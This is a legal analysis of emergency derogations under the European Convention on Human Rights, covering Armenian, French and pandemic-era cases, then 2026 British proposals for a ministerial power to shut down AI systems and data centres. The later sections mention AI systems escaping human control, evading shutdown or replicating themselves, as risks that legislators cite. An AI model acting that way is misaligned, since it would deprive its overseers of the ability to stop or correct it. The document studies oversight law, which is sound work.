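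Strasbourg Observers (2021), an academic blog about the Court, puts more weight than the judges did on the authorities' part in the escalation, and treats it as the reason the government could not show a threat to the nation. The judges said only that the police operation "may have played a role" in the later violence, and based their conclusion on the lack of evidence. A rule that a State could never derogate in an emergency it had helped to cause would be difficult, since the population might still need protection.

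Because the derogation had failed, Armenia had to defend the ban under Article 10 alone. The Court accepted that the ban was meant to prevent disorder. But the government had not argued that the blocked editions contained hate speech or incitement, and the only apparent reason for stopping them was that the newspaper criticised the authorities. The ban was therefore not necessary in a democratic society. Censorship also appeared to have made the crisis worse, as the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights had reported that it "contributed to rumours and anxiety among the population".

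The company had also been unable to get any court to hear its complaint. The Administrative Court said that only the Constitutional Court could review the President's decree, and the Constitutional Court said that a private company had no right to request a review. The Strasbourg Court held that this impaired "the very essence" of the right of access to a court.

The Court awarded the company 9,000 euros for non-financial harm, which for a business can include damage to its reputation and disruption of its management. It rejected the company's claim for another 18,000 euros for thirteen lost issues because the company had filed no documents to support the figure. A technology company seeking compensation for financial losses from an unlawful halt order would presumably need to document them.

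### A rally in another city

On the same day, the Court decided a case from Gyumri, Armenia's second-largest city. Levon Barseghyan, a journalist and activist, had tried to enter the city's main square on 2 March 2008 to hold a protest. The police ordered him to leave and to stop calling on others to join him. He refused, and a court later fined him the equivalent of about 110 euros.

In *Case of Barseghyan v. Armenia* (2021), Armenia's emergency decree and derogation covered only Yerevan. Armenia argued that the danger had spread, because the events in the capital might be repeated in Gyumri. The European Court of Human Rights refused to extend the derogation to territory "not explicitly named in the notice", because it thought that doing so would defeat the purpose of the strict necessity test. It also found a breach of freedom of assembly, since the Armenian court had relied on the situation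 in the capital to justify a blanket ban elsewhere.

The rule applies even if the danger does spread. Governments can easily comply, because they can amend their notices as events develop. Armenia had sent Strasbourg a second and a third communication within two weeks. If the government had believed there was an emergency in Gyumri, it could have said so then.

### Terrorism powers at a climate summit

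Territory is fairly easy to check. The French case of the Domenjoud brothers raised a harder problem, because the government had declared the emergency in response to one danger and used its emergency powers against another.

Islamist attackers killed 130 people in and around Paris on the night of 13 November 2015. France declared a state of emergency the next day. On 24 November it notified the Council of Europe of measures it considered necessary "to prevent the commission of further terrorist attacks". World leaders were due in Paris on 30 November for COP21, a United Nations climate summit.

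The emergency law allowed the Minister of the Interior to restrict the movements of anyone whose conduct gave substantial grounds to suspect a threat to public safety. On 25 November he used it against Cédric and Joël Domenjoud, whom he described as leaders of a radical protest movement. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Domenjoud v. France* (2024) records that for about sixteen days neither man could leave his municipality, and each had to report to the police three times a day and stay at home from 8 p.m. to 6 a.m. The minister did not allege that either was connected with terrorism. He argued that violent protests would draw away police officers needed to prevent attacks.

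He used the power sparingly. Officials proposed 103 such orders in connection with the summit. The authorities rejected 76 and enforced only 12.

The Court first found that the orders restricted the brothers' movement but did not deprive them of liberty. Joël, for instance, had been able to give daily press interviews and host "anti-COP21 coffee hours" in a library. The orders therefore fell under freedom of movement, a qualified right in one of the Convention's protocols.

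The Court then held that a State may not use emergency legislation for measures unrelated to the emergency. An indirect link can be enough if it is "strong enough to eliminate any possibility of abuse". Hardly any power could meet that standard if it were taken literally, but in practice the Court examined the factual link between the measures and the emergency. The police had many sites and people to protect, the attacks had taken place only days before, and large gatherings were particularly exposed. Serious riots could have weakened the effort against terrorism.

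This reasoning applied to Cédric but not Joël, because the intelligence services had much stronger evidence against Cédric. The evidence was in *notes blanches*, unsigned intelligence reports that French courts may use if they are detailed and the person concerned has had a chance to challenge them.

| | Cédric Domenjoud | Joël Domenjoud |
|---|---|---|
| Planning for the summit | led or attended six meetings with activists known for violence; said he would seek a job that gave him access to the venue | attended several meetings, with no sign that he planned violence |
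| Raid on a nuclear waste agency's site in August 2015 | took part; raiders threw petrol bombs at police | helped organise the protest camp nearby; no evidence that he joined the raid |
| Past record | broke through a police roadblock; convicted of causing damage | no convictions |
| Answer to the intelligence | denied it without trying to show errors | replied point by point, with six witness statements |
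| Result | no violation | violation |

The French courts had handled Joël's case poorly. The first judge refused to consider the merits of his urgent application, finding no urgency even though the order was already in force. France's highest administrative court then stated that he had taken part in the August raid, although the intelligence notes did not show this. The Strasbourg Court held that his radical opinions and his relationship to his brother could not justify the order.

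Since the order against Joël had failed the ordinary test, the Court turned to Article 15. It accepted that terrorism threatened the life of the French nation. Five further attacks killed 92 people before the state of emergency ended in November 2017. The Court also accepted that ordinary law was inadequate, because France had no comparable preventive power outside a state of emergency. On that reasoning, a State can cite a gap in its ordinary law to support emergency measures, even if its legislature could have filled the gap earlier.

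The derogation still did not cover the order. The Court held that a derogation covers only measures with a "sufficiently strong link" to its declared aim, because the duty to inform the Council of Europe of the reasons for a derogation would otherwise have no effect. The government had not convincingly shown that restricting Joël served to prevent terrorism. The Court awarded him 1,500 euros.

The argument about police numbers worked for one brother and not the other because it depended on each man being likely to cause trouble. If Joël posed no proven risk of violence, then confining him saved the police no work, and his order had no link to terrorism. Once it failed the ordinary test, it was therefore almost certain to fail under Article 15 too, as one would expect for a qualified right. Cédric's order passed the ordinary test, so the Court never considered whether the derogation covered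 it.

One judge, Mourou-Vikström, dissented on Joël. She thought the brothers shared the same purpose and methods, and that Joël's leading role in meetings to plan the protests showed he endorsed them completely. This is a reasonable inference about his sympathies, but the majority wanted evidence of what he himself was likely to do.

No judgment of 2025 or 2026 appears to have changed these rules. According to Strasbourg Observers, the Grand Chamber dealt with armed conflict and how the Convention fits with the law of war in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v Russia* (2025). Its May 2026 judgment in *Yasak v Türkiye* arose from the mass prosecutions that followed the coup attempt, but Strasbourg Observers discussed it as a case about criminal intent.

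## 2020 to 2024: whether the pandemic called for derogation

Until 2020, the leading cases on Article 15 concerned people who had used violence or whom governments suspected of planning it. The COVID-19 pandemic involved no human enemy, and a suspected AI catastrophe might not either. Governments had to act before scientists knew much about the virus, and their measures restricted whole populations. Every member State of the Council of Europe limited some fundamental rights, including the freedom to assemble in public, but only ten derogated from the Convention.

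### Ten derogations and many similar lockdowns

Jovičić (2020), in *COVID-19 restrictions on human rights in the light of the case-law*, lists the ten: Albania, Armenia, Estonia, Georgia, Latvia, Moldova, North Macedonia, Romania, San Marino and Serbia. All gave notice in March or April 2020. Jovičić also records which rights eight of them restricted:

| State | Rights |
|---|---|
| Albania, Latvia, North Macedonia, Romania | private life, assembly, property, education, movement |
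| Georgia | the same five, and liberty |
| Estonia | the same five, liberty and fair trial |
| Moldova | assembly, education, movement |
| Armenia | assembly, property, movement, freedom of the press |

Only Estonia and Georgia derogated from the right to liberty, although lockdowns confined people to their homes for much of the day. Armenia told the media to report only official information, as it had in Yerevan in 2008.

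These derogations were mostly short. Romania's state of emergency lasted from 16 March to 14 May 2020, and by October at least seven of the ten States had withdrawn their derogations.

The pattern was similar worldwide. *Human Rights in Times of Emergency* (Binder, Cerna and colleagues, 2025), a report for the International Law Association, states that 107 States declared an emergency at home because of the pandemic, but only 31 notified an international human rights body. The severity of the measures does not explain the difference, since many States with very drastic restrictions did not derogate, while a few with milder ones did.

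Belgium decided that it did not need to derogate. It considered its limits on assembly, movement and education proportionate to the health risk, so the Convention's ordinary articles already allowed them. Lithuania considered derogating over its measures of March to June 2020 and reached the same conclusion.

States have since derogated over other crises that involved no violence at home. In 2022 Moldova derogated over a shortage of natural gas, and its measures included limits on buying and distributing gas and control over media coverage of the crisis. Türkiye derogated in 2023 after an earthquake, when the authorities stopped people from returning to unsafe homes. Governments evidently believe that Article 15 can cover accidents and shortages, but they have no consistent practice on when to use it.

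### Greene's case for derogating

Greene (2020) argued on 1 April 2020, early in the first lockdowns, that States should derogate. He thought the measures were necessary and called the pandemic the closest thing there would ever be to an "ideal state of emergency". He was concerned about what would happen to the law afterwards.

Greene argues that if a state derogates under Article 15, judges who approve a lockdown approve it only for the emergency. If they approve it under the ordinary articles instead, their reasoning becomes part of the law for normal times, and a later government can rely on it in other crises, such as terrorism, where the need for such powers is much less obvious.

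The argument is strongest for the right to liberty. One of the grounds for detention in Article 5 is to prevent the spread of infectious diseases. In *Enhorn v Sweden*, which concerned a man with HIV, the Court had held that the State may detain an infected person only as a last resort, after finding milder measures insufficient. It was unclear whether this ground covered healthy people at all. Without a derogation, a court that wanted to uphold a strict lockdown would have two options:

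1. It could hold that a lockdown restricts movement but does not take away liberty, so Article 5 does not apply. Governments could then try similar confinement in other crises. A separate protocol protects freedom of movement, but some States, including the United Kingdom and Türkiye, have not ratified it.
2. It could hold that Article 5 allows the State to detain healthy people to stop a disease. The State could then confine anyone without having to show anything about that person.

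Greene thought that either ruling would weaken the right to liberty permanently, and that a derogation would spare the Court the choice.

He also answered the concern, raised by some members of the European Parliament, that a derogation invites abuse. Hungary's new emergency powers were the most worrying in Europe that week, and Hungary had not derogated. In his view, calling draconian powers ordinary does not make them safer, and a government that uses them without derogating avoids the extra supervision that a derogation brings.

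### The case for the ordinary limits

Jovičić takes the opposing view that States have no need to derogate from a right that has its own limitation clause, because the clause already permits wider restrictions in an emergency. The Convention allows States to restrict assembly, private life and movement to protect public health. The United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, also advised States early in the pandemic to rely on ordinary restrictions on rights instead of derogating if they could.

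Binder and colleagues suggest that the Committee may have feared the effect of emergency rhetoric on judges and the public. People tend to rally behind a government that has declared an emergency, and may then accept measures that go further than the danger requires. A State that does not derogate has to meet a test at least as strict as the one in Article 15.

Greene replies that a court under pressure will loosen the ordinary proportionality test to fit the crisis, and that if the test can accommodate every emergency measure, Article 15 will no longer have any practical effect.

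The two sides also disagree about how the law should handle the end of an emergency. COVID-19 never vanished, but its danger to society gradually declined. Binder and colleagues think a proportionality test may suit such a decline better than asking only whether an emergency exists, since judges can demand stronger reasons as the danger falls. Greene thinks the gradual decline is a reason to have a formal boundary, because it is usually obvious when a country needs exceptional powers but much less obvious when it no longer does. A State that derogates must at least report when its measures end.

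The record of derogations gives only modest support to the idea that derogating keeps emergency powers from outlasting a crisis. Türkiye derogated after the attempted coup of 2016, but its emergency decrees made about 1,000 permanent changes to national laws, according to Binder and colleagues. Britain's power of extended detention also became permanent after years under a derogation. Powers can outlast a crisis without a derogation too. Germany changed its criminal procedure in response to left-wing terrorism in the 1970s without formally declaring an emergency.

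Binder and colleagues think the main advantage of a derogation may be procedural, because a public notice makes a State's conduct easier to monitor. How much a notice helps depends on what it contains, and only 15 of the 22 States that notified the United Nations of pandemic derogations from the Covenant described the measures they had taken.

Greene's case is therefore more persuasive for liberty, where Article 5 leaves no room for balancing, than for assembly or property.

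### Fifty-two days of lockdown in Romania

In *Terheş v. Romania* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights considered whether a lockdown deprived a person of liberty. From 24 March to 14 May 2020, people in Romania could leave home only for listed reasons, such as work, shopping for essentials, urgent medical care, helping a relative or short exercise nearby. They had to carry a document stating their reason, and the police could fine those who broke the rules. Cristian-Vasile Terheş, a member of the European Parliament, complained that this amounted to 52 days of detention without any decision about him personally.

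The Court unanimously declared the complaint inadmissible because he had not lost his liberty within the meaning of Article 5. It considered the type of measure, its length, its effects and how the authorities had applied it:

- The lockdown was a general measure that applied to everyone.
- Terheş could go out for various reasons and at any time of day when he needed to.
- The authorities did not monitor him individually.
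- He did not claim that he had to live in a closely confined area or that he had no social contact.
- He had not explained in concrete terms how the lockdown affected him.

This was the first of the two rulings that Greene had warned about. Writing for Strasbourg Observers (2021), he said the Court had fallen "at the first hurdle". He objected especially to the Court's view that a lockdown applying to everybody was less like detention than an order against one person. He thought the Court should have considered that the rules contained no safeguards specific to the individual, since the State could confine people without any suspicion that they were infected.

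Both points have some force. A rule that applies to everyone is less likely to single out the government's opponents, and it also binds ministers and voters. But confinement at home restricts a person just as much when everyone else is confined too, and an individual order would at least have to give a reason that the person could dispute.

The ruling also shows a weakness in Greene's solution. Romania had derogated, but the Court still had to rule on Article 5, because it usually considers the article before the derogation. It found no need to consider whether the derogation was valid. Romania had not listed the right to liberty among the rights it was restricting. If it had, the judges might have been more willing to call the lockdown a detention, since the government could still have relied on the derogation as a defence, but they would still have considered Article 5 first.

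*Terheş* is a fairly narrow precedent because the applicant relied only on the right to liberty, not on freedom of movement, and said little about his own life under lockdown. Someone who had no permitted reason to go out might have a better case.

In the one passage of the decision that bears on the emergency test, the Court had "no doubt" that the pandemic could have very serious consequences for health, society, the economy and the functioning of the State. This is close to the threat to organised life described in *Lawless*, but the Court was discussing the background to Article 5 and did not rule that there was an emergency under Article 15.

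### The Swiss ban on gatherings

Switzerland did not derogate. On 13 March 2020 its government banned gatherings of 100 people or more, but let its cantons make exceptions, for example for the exercise of political rights. From 17 March it banned all public and private gatherings and no longer named political rights as a reason for an exception. The maximum penalty was three years in prison. The ban lasted until 30 May, when the government allowed gatherings of up to 30 people.

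The Communauté genevoise d'action syndicale (CGAS), a Geneva association that defends workers' interests, gave up its plans for a demonstration on 1 May and complained to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Communauté genevoise d'action syndicale (CGAS) v. Switzerland* (2022), a Chamber of the Court found a breach of freedom of assembly by four votes to three.

The Chamber accepted that the threat was very serious, that little was known about the virus at first and that States had to react quickly. It also recognised that the Convention obliges States to protect life and health. But it held that a blanket ban is a drastic measure that needs strong reasons and particularly thorough scrutiny by the courts. It was troubled by three features of the Swiss ban.

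The Chamber first compared public gatherings with workplaces. Factories and offices could stay open with hundreds of people inside if employers took precautions. The government had not explained why people could not meet outdoors with similar precautions, and the Chamber said that a restriction is necessary only if no milder measure would achieve the same end. France, which intervened later in the case, argued that precautions are harder to supervise at a public gathering. That is plausible for a large march, but less so for the demonstration CGAS had proposed, with 20 people standing on a bridge.

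The second was the lack of review. The Chamber did not expect long parliamentary debates before urgent measures, but it thought their absence made independent review by the courts "all the more vital". It found that while the ban was in force, no Swiss court had weighed it against the freedom it restricted. The third was the severity of the penalties, which could deter people from organising even a peaceful event.

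The government had pointed out that it tightened the rules only as the virus spread, extended them for short periods and relaxed them in stages. Judge Krenc, who voted with the majority, wrote that the authorities must keep revising such assessments as new data arrive. The Chamber, however, assessed the two and a half months as a whole and did not say when the ban became excessive. The last 19 days were probably the hardest to defend, because shops, restaurants and museums had reopened on 11 May.

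The Chamber also noted that Switzerland had not derogated and so had to comply fully with the right to assembly. Binder and colleagues read this as a hint that the Court might be more lenient with States that do derogate, but they think it unclear whether a derogation would have changed the result. They think the Court has become stricter with derogating States too, and that a notice of derogation now makes a difference only in a rather narrow range of cases.

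### Why the Grand Chamber dismissed the complaint

The Chamber's judgment in *Communauté genevoise d'action syndicale (CGAS) v. Switzerland* never became final because the case went to the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights. In 2023, the Grand Chamber declared the complaint inadmissible by twelve votes to five because the association had not exhausted domestic remedies, meaning it had not given the Swiss courts a proper chance to deal with the complaint.

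The Grand Chamber held that CGAS could have challenged the government's ordinance indirectly, although Swiss law did not allow a direct challenge. CGAS could have asked the canton for an exemption, appealed against a refusal and asked the judges in that appeal to decide whether the ordinance was lawful. It had applied for permission for its event on 1 May but dropped the application before it received a formal decision. Doubts about whether an appeal would succeed did not excuse CGAS from bringing one.

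The Grand Chamber also disagreed that the ban was a general measure applying regardless of individual facts, because cantons could still grant exemptions for an overriding public interest. It stressed that national authorities have wide latitude in health policy, and that the uncertainty of the crisis made it all the more important for national courts to weigh the competing interests first.

The five dissenters thought this remedy existed only in theory. Cantons had granted exemptions for events such as municipal assemblies and religious gatherings, but none had granted one for a political event. The canton's court had examined a case brought by another group, Climate Strike. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court then took almost a year over the appeal and declined to rule on the merits, partly because the health situation had changed.

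On the facts, the dissenters seem to have the stronger argument about how useful an appeal would have been, since a ruling a year after 1 May does not help people who wanted to demonstrate that day. The majority's approach still has a good rationale, because judges in Strasbourg need findings about the local danger and the available alternatives, and national courts are the natural source of these. The three judges who dissented in the earlier Chamber judgment had already complained that their colleagues were turning Strasbourg into a court of first instance.

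The Grand Chamber did not decide whether the Swiss ban was proportionate. A lawyer can therefore still use the Chamber's reasons for condemning the ban as arguments, but not as an established rule.

The Court did rule on the merits of a similar ban in *Central Unitaria de Traballadores/as v Spain* (2024). It found that Spain had not breached freedom of assembly by refusing to let a trade union demonstrate on 1 May 2020. Unlike CGAS, the union had gone to the national courts, which ruled before the planned date. Spain had not derogated either, so the judgment shows that a State could defend a severe pandemic restriction under the ordinary article on freedom of assembly.

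This supports the view that derogation was unnecessary for gatherings. Greene could answer that it also confirms his fear, because the Court's approval is now part of the ordinary law on assembly.

The Strasbourg Court was slow to review pandemic measures. Stoyanova (2024) lists complaints about restrictions on movement in Serbia and Slovakia that the Court sent to those governments for a response only in 2023. If a measure lasts only weeks, national courts are likely to be the only ones that can rule on it while it is in force.

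### Closed businesses and the right to property

Lockdowns also closed businesses. Switzerland shut restaurants, museums and cinemas in March 2020 but let food shops, banks, petrol stations and hotels stay open. Seven of the eight States in the table restricted the right to property. By March 2022 the European Court of Human Rights had received pandemic complaints under that right too, according to its factsheet *COVID-19 health crisis* (2022).

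Property is a qualified right, and a case from an earlier economic crisis suggests how much room it leaves governments. In *Koufaki and ADEDY v Greece* (2013), public servants complained that cuts to their pay and pensions breached their right to property. Binder and colleagues report that the Court rejected the complaints as manifestly ill-founded because an exceptional crisis "without precedent in recent Greek history" justified the cuts. A pay cut is different from an order that stops a business from trading, so *Koufaki* does not settle how the Court should treat closures.

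Based on the CGAS litigation, the owner of a closed restaurant might ask why the State had let a comparable business stay open with precautions but not the restaurant. The government could reply that the Convention permits general rules for defined situations, even if they are hard on some individuals, so it did not need separate evidence about each restaurant. That reply would be weaker if the rule had stayed in place for months while the evidence about the virus improved. The owner would have to use any exemption procedure and the national courts before complaining to Strasbourg.

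## 2026: British proposals for a power to shut down AI systems

Any restriction of a Convention right needs a legal basis, so a halt order would be unlawful, however grave the danger, unless national law allowed a minister to make it. In 2026 members of both Houses of the British Parliament drafted such a power and tried to add it to a government Bill on cyber security, but the government refused.

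### How the amendment came about

The Bill began in the House of Commons on 12 November 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). The Bill amends regulations that require operators of essential services, such as energy companies, to protect their computer networks. It extends these duties to data centres and to contractors that manage other organisations' IT, and lets ministers give regulated companies directions on national security grounds.

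Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a power to shut down AI systems in new clause 12 (NC12), an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists eleven sponsors, one an independent and the others from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru. The campaign group ControlAI worked with Sobel on the proposal. Its page *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes his warning that superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts". In a debate on 2 June 2026, Sobel named two types of national emergency that Britain should prepare for, one involving climate and nature and the other AI and data centres (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026).

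The Commons debated NC12 on 16 June. According to the official record, Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network/Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Sobel said the power would be only for catastrophic risks. He expected it to cost little, since only a handful of data centres would need new equipment and some already had it. Melanie Ward, another Labour MP, said of AI systems that escaped human control: "We must be able to switch off those systems if we need to". She pointed out that the United States, citing national security, had just restricted foreign access to two models made by the AI company Anthropic.

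The supporters' examples of damage came from attacks by people. A 2024 ransomware attack on the health service disrupted more than 11,000 appointments and cost at least £32.7 million. A 2020 attack, which a third Labour supporter, Luke Myer, attributed to a Russian criminal group, left about 135,000 residents of Redcar and Cleveland without online public services. These cases show how much harm a network failure can do, but not how likely an AI system is to cause one. As evidence of that likelihood, Sobel and Ward relied mainly on what AI models could already do. Ward said that Anthropic's Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

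Sobel invited the minister to add the clause to the Bill and did not ask for a vote on it. The Commons voted on three other amendments that day and rejected them all (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). The Bill then passed its third reading without NC12.

### What would have triggered a shutdown

New Clause 12 (NC12) would have allowed ministers to make regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems "used or deployed by a data centre". Its text appears in the debate transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

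NC12 defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can infer from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, digital content, recommendations or decisions, or how to influence a physical or virtual environment in pursuit of an objective. This definition had no threshold for size or ability, so it would probably cover an online shop's recommendation software as well as the most advanced models. The words "used or deployed" narrowed the clause somewhat, because the system had to be available to a "substantial number" of individuals in the United Kingdom, or to providers and operators of essential services. The clause did not say what number was substantial.

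Before ordering a shutdown, the Secretary of State would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that:

1. there was a security or operational compromise of at least one relevant network or information system;
2. the use or operation of an AI system that met the definition had caused the compromise or contributed to it;
3. the compromise posed a catastrophic risk.

The first condition required the minister to have reason to think that a network was already compromised, so evidence that a model could attack the electricity grid would not have been enough on its own. Read literally, the second condition also excluded a model that its developer had not yet made available to anyone, even if that model had broken into a network.

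The second condition was otherwise broad. It applied "whether through autonomous or non-autonomous means", so it covered both an AI system acting by itself and a person using one as a tool. A criminal's use of a chatbot to write part of a malicious program might have met the condition, since the AI system only had to contribute to the compromise.

A catastrophic risk meant one with a "reasonable likelihood" of causing or contributing to any of the following:

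- large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services;
- significant degradation of the country's national security, defence or intelligence capabilities;
- severe, large-scale harm to human life.

A minister could therefore have acted on the first or second ground even if nobody's life was in danger. Sobel told the Commons that the definition followed the high-impact threshold in the national risk register, the government's list of major dangers, but the clause did not mention the register. It also did not use the language of Article 15, so a situation might meet only one of the two tests.

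### Reports, court orders and restarting

Within seven days of ordering a shutdown, the Secretary of State would have had to give Parliament a report with the reasons, and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. NC12 did not provide for a vote to approve or cancel the order.

The clause tied the right to apply to the High Court to a second set of powers, for enforcement, so the right was narrower than Sobel described when he said that any operator who received a shutdown order could apply at once. Ministers could use these enforcement powers if they reasonably believed that someone had broken the clause's rules or might be about to. They could close premises, turn off systems or take any other action necessary to control the risk. They would have had to give the operator or provider written reasons as soon as reasonably practicable and tell them of their right to apply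 to the court.

An operator that obeyed the original order would not have had this right under the clause, though it could presumably have challenged the order through ordinary judicial review. On an application under the clause, the High Court could have made "any order it thinks fit". It could have confirmed, changed or cancelled the requirements, added new ones, or ordered compensation. The clause did not specify when compensation would be due and gave no rights to customers who depended on the system.

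Regulations under NC12 would also have required data centre operators to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line to the Secretary of State and hold regular emergency exercises. Failure to meet these requirements would have been an offence.

Before a data centre could restart, its operator would have had to report on the incident and take measures to prevent another. NC12 did not name anyone to decide whether those measures were good enough. It set no expiry date for a shutdown and did not require the minister to review it periodically. Ministers could perhaps have added a time limit in the regulations, but the clause did not oblige them to.

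The last part of NC12 required a report to Parliament every six months on possible causes of AI emergencies, including systems "described as 'superintelligent AI'". ControlAI said this could be the first legal definition of superintelligence. The definition would have had little legal effect, because the phrase appeared only in the list of subjects for the reports and the power to order a shutdown did not depend on how intelligent a system was.

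### Four proposals in the Lords

The Bill went to the House of Lords on 17 June. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a revised version of NC12 with Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) gives the text as it stood on 26 August.

The trigger was almost the same, but the new version also covered "AI providers", meaning anyone who deploys AI systems on a substantial scale. They would have the same duties as data centre operators to prepare for a shutdown and to meet conditions before restarting. Anyone who broke these rules could go to prison for up to two years. The new version still had no expiry date. After renumbering, the duty to give reasons mistakenly referred to the subsection on prison sentences instead of the one on enforcement powers, an error that a later draft could easily correct.

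Lord Clement-Jones proposed a second clause that would give powers to the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. The Institute could set safety standards for certain frontier systems, inspect them, and suspend or restrict any that failed. It could act before any security compromise if a system's capabilities posed a "material risk" to the networks behind essential services. Ministers would have to make regulations covering notice, representations and appeals.

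Baroness Kidron's "red lines" clause went further by reversing the burden of proof. A company whose AI product counted as a "relevant digital service" under the cyber security rules would have to show that the product could not do certain things, such as evade shutdown, replicate itself dangerously or carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. The Institute would have to approve the product before anyone made it available in Britain.

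The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, proposed government amendments on the same list to create "vendor-related directions", which would let a minister order certain providers of essential services to stop using a supplier's product, or to remove or disable it. The wording is wide enough to cover an AI model. But the order would go to the customer, such as a power company, so the supplier could still offer the model to other customers.

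| Proposal | What could be ordered | Danger required | Is proportionality a condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC12 and Lord Clement-Jones's version | shutdown of a data centre or AI system | a network compromise that poses a catastrophic risk | not expressly |
| AI Security Institute clause | suspension or restriction of a frontier system that fails safety standards | capabilities that pose a material risk to essential networks | the Institute must have regard to the desirability of proportionate regulation |
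| Red lines | no release before approval | none; the company must show that the product lacks the listed abilities | not expressly |
| Vendor-related directions | an end to an essential service's use of a product | a risk to national security that "arises or could arise" | yes, and so is necessity |

### The government's objection and its own amendment

Newspapers and trade sites covered the Lords proposal in early September. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* that its supporters saw a need for a "vital safety net". Some industry reaction was more cautious. Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* the view that British companies also needed to rely less on foreign technology.

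The government rejected the kill switch. According to a BBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the government argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere or others developed it there.

This objection concerns whether a shutdown would work, not whether it would be lawful. It is strongest for a system that runs abroad and attacks British networks over the internet, since closing a data centre in London would not stop it, and weaker for one that runs in Britain. Sobel had told the Commons that Greater London was the largest data centre market in Europe, and that the government could regulate data centres because they were on British soil.

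The objection is also hard to reconcile with what ministers were considering at the time. On 4 September, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. Such a power would presumably face the same difficulty with systems abroad. Ministers may have meant something narrower, such as keeping a model away from essential services.

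On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment was meant to help the government learn how AI cyber security incidents happen and to prevent them from recurring. Much of the detail would come later in secondary legislation, after consultation with industry.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, criticised even this proposal as an attempt to regulate companies abroad, arguing that it would give the government "very broad discretion" to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. A month earlier, the government had dismissed a shutdown power partly because dangerous AI might be abroad.

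The Bill was still before Parliament at that point. According to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, it had its second reading in the Lords on 14 July and committee sittings on 1 and 3 September. The October amendment shows the text was not final.

### Little discussion of Convention rights

Sobel called NC12 "legally sound and proportionate" and cited the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the general British law on emergency powers, as a precedent. Ward said that NC12 provided for proportionality and accountability. Sobel, Ward and Myer did not mention the Convention or Article 15.

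In early September the Bill's page on Parliament's website listed no human rights memorandum and no report from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which had examined the detention law of 2001 in detail. Two Lords committees had reported on the Bill, the Constitution Committee on 1 July and the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee on 21 July, both before the first published list of Lords amendments, dated 22 July. In any case, a government memorandum would normally have analysed the Bill as introduced, not a backbencher's amendment.

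The main argument about human rights in the Commons concerned a different part of the Bill. Sir Iain Duncan Smith, a Conservative, wanted an amendment to stop British regulators from sharing information with countries that could not guarantee a fair trial. Sobel supported him, but the Commons rejected the amendment by 246 votes to 162. In October the government moved some way towards his position by proposing to limit international sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

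## Whether an AI halt order would need a derogation

A government could probably halt most AI systems without derogating from the Convention. A shutdown would mainly affect the rights to property, freedom of expression, private life and access to a court. The first three expressly allow restrictions for public safety or the general interest. A derogation would matter only for harsher measures, such as detaining a company's engineers. No court has applied these rights to a halt order, so this argument relies on cases about other businesses and services.

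### The property of developers and data centre operators

Article 1 of Protocol No. 1, the Convention's right to property, protects companies as well as people. A data centre, the chips inside it and the copyright in a company's software would normally count as possessions. Future profits would usually count only if the company had already earned them or had an enforceable claim to them.

Under the article, a State may take property only in the public interest and under conditions set by law, but it may pass such laws as it "deems necessary" to control the use of property in the general interest. In both cases, the Strasbourg Court asks whether the State struck a fair balance between the general interest and the burden on the owner. Taking property without paying an amount reasonably related to its value is normally disproportionate, but if the State only controls its use, the lack of compensation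 is one factor among several.

A halt order would probably count as control of the use of property, because the company would keep its computers and its model. In *Tre Traktörer AB v Sweden* (1989), the authorities withdrew a restaurant's licence to serve alcohol after finding irregularities in its accounts, and the restaurant closed. The Court accepted that the burden was heavy but found no breach of the right to property, given Sweden's interest in controlling the sale of alcohol. Sweden had not derogated, and because there was no breach, it did not need to.

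Preventing a national disaster is a more important aim than controlling the sale of alcohol. But the restaurant was suspected of breaking the rules, whereas an AI company might have done nothing wrong, and a court would probably count that in the company's favour. An order to delete a model would be harder to defend than an order to switch it off, because the company could not get the model back and deletion would therefore look more like a taking.

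### Users' speech and private life

Article 10 protects the right to receive information as well as the right to express oneself. It is unsettled whether a chatbot's text is the company's own expression. Users have a more straightforward claim, since they use these systems to write and look things up.

In *Cengiz and Others v Turkey* (2015), the Court let three legal academics challenge a block on YouTube because they were active users, although the block was not aimed at them. They won because Turkish law gave no power to block the whole site. In *Ahmet Yıldırım v Turkey* (2012), a Turkish court wanted to block a single website, but the telecommunications authority said it could do so only by blocking all of Google Sites. The resulting block cut Yıldırım off from his own academic site, which had nothing to do with the case. The Court found a breach, partly because the Turkish judges had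 not considered a narrower block or the effect on other users.

These cases allow a government to close a service that many people use, but they require a clear legal basis and some thought about the people who lose access. Many businesses build their products on another company's model, so a halt order against one model could disable many unrelated services.

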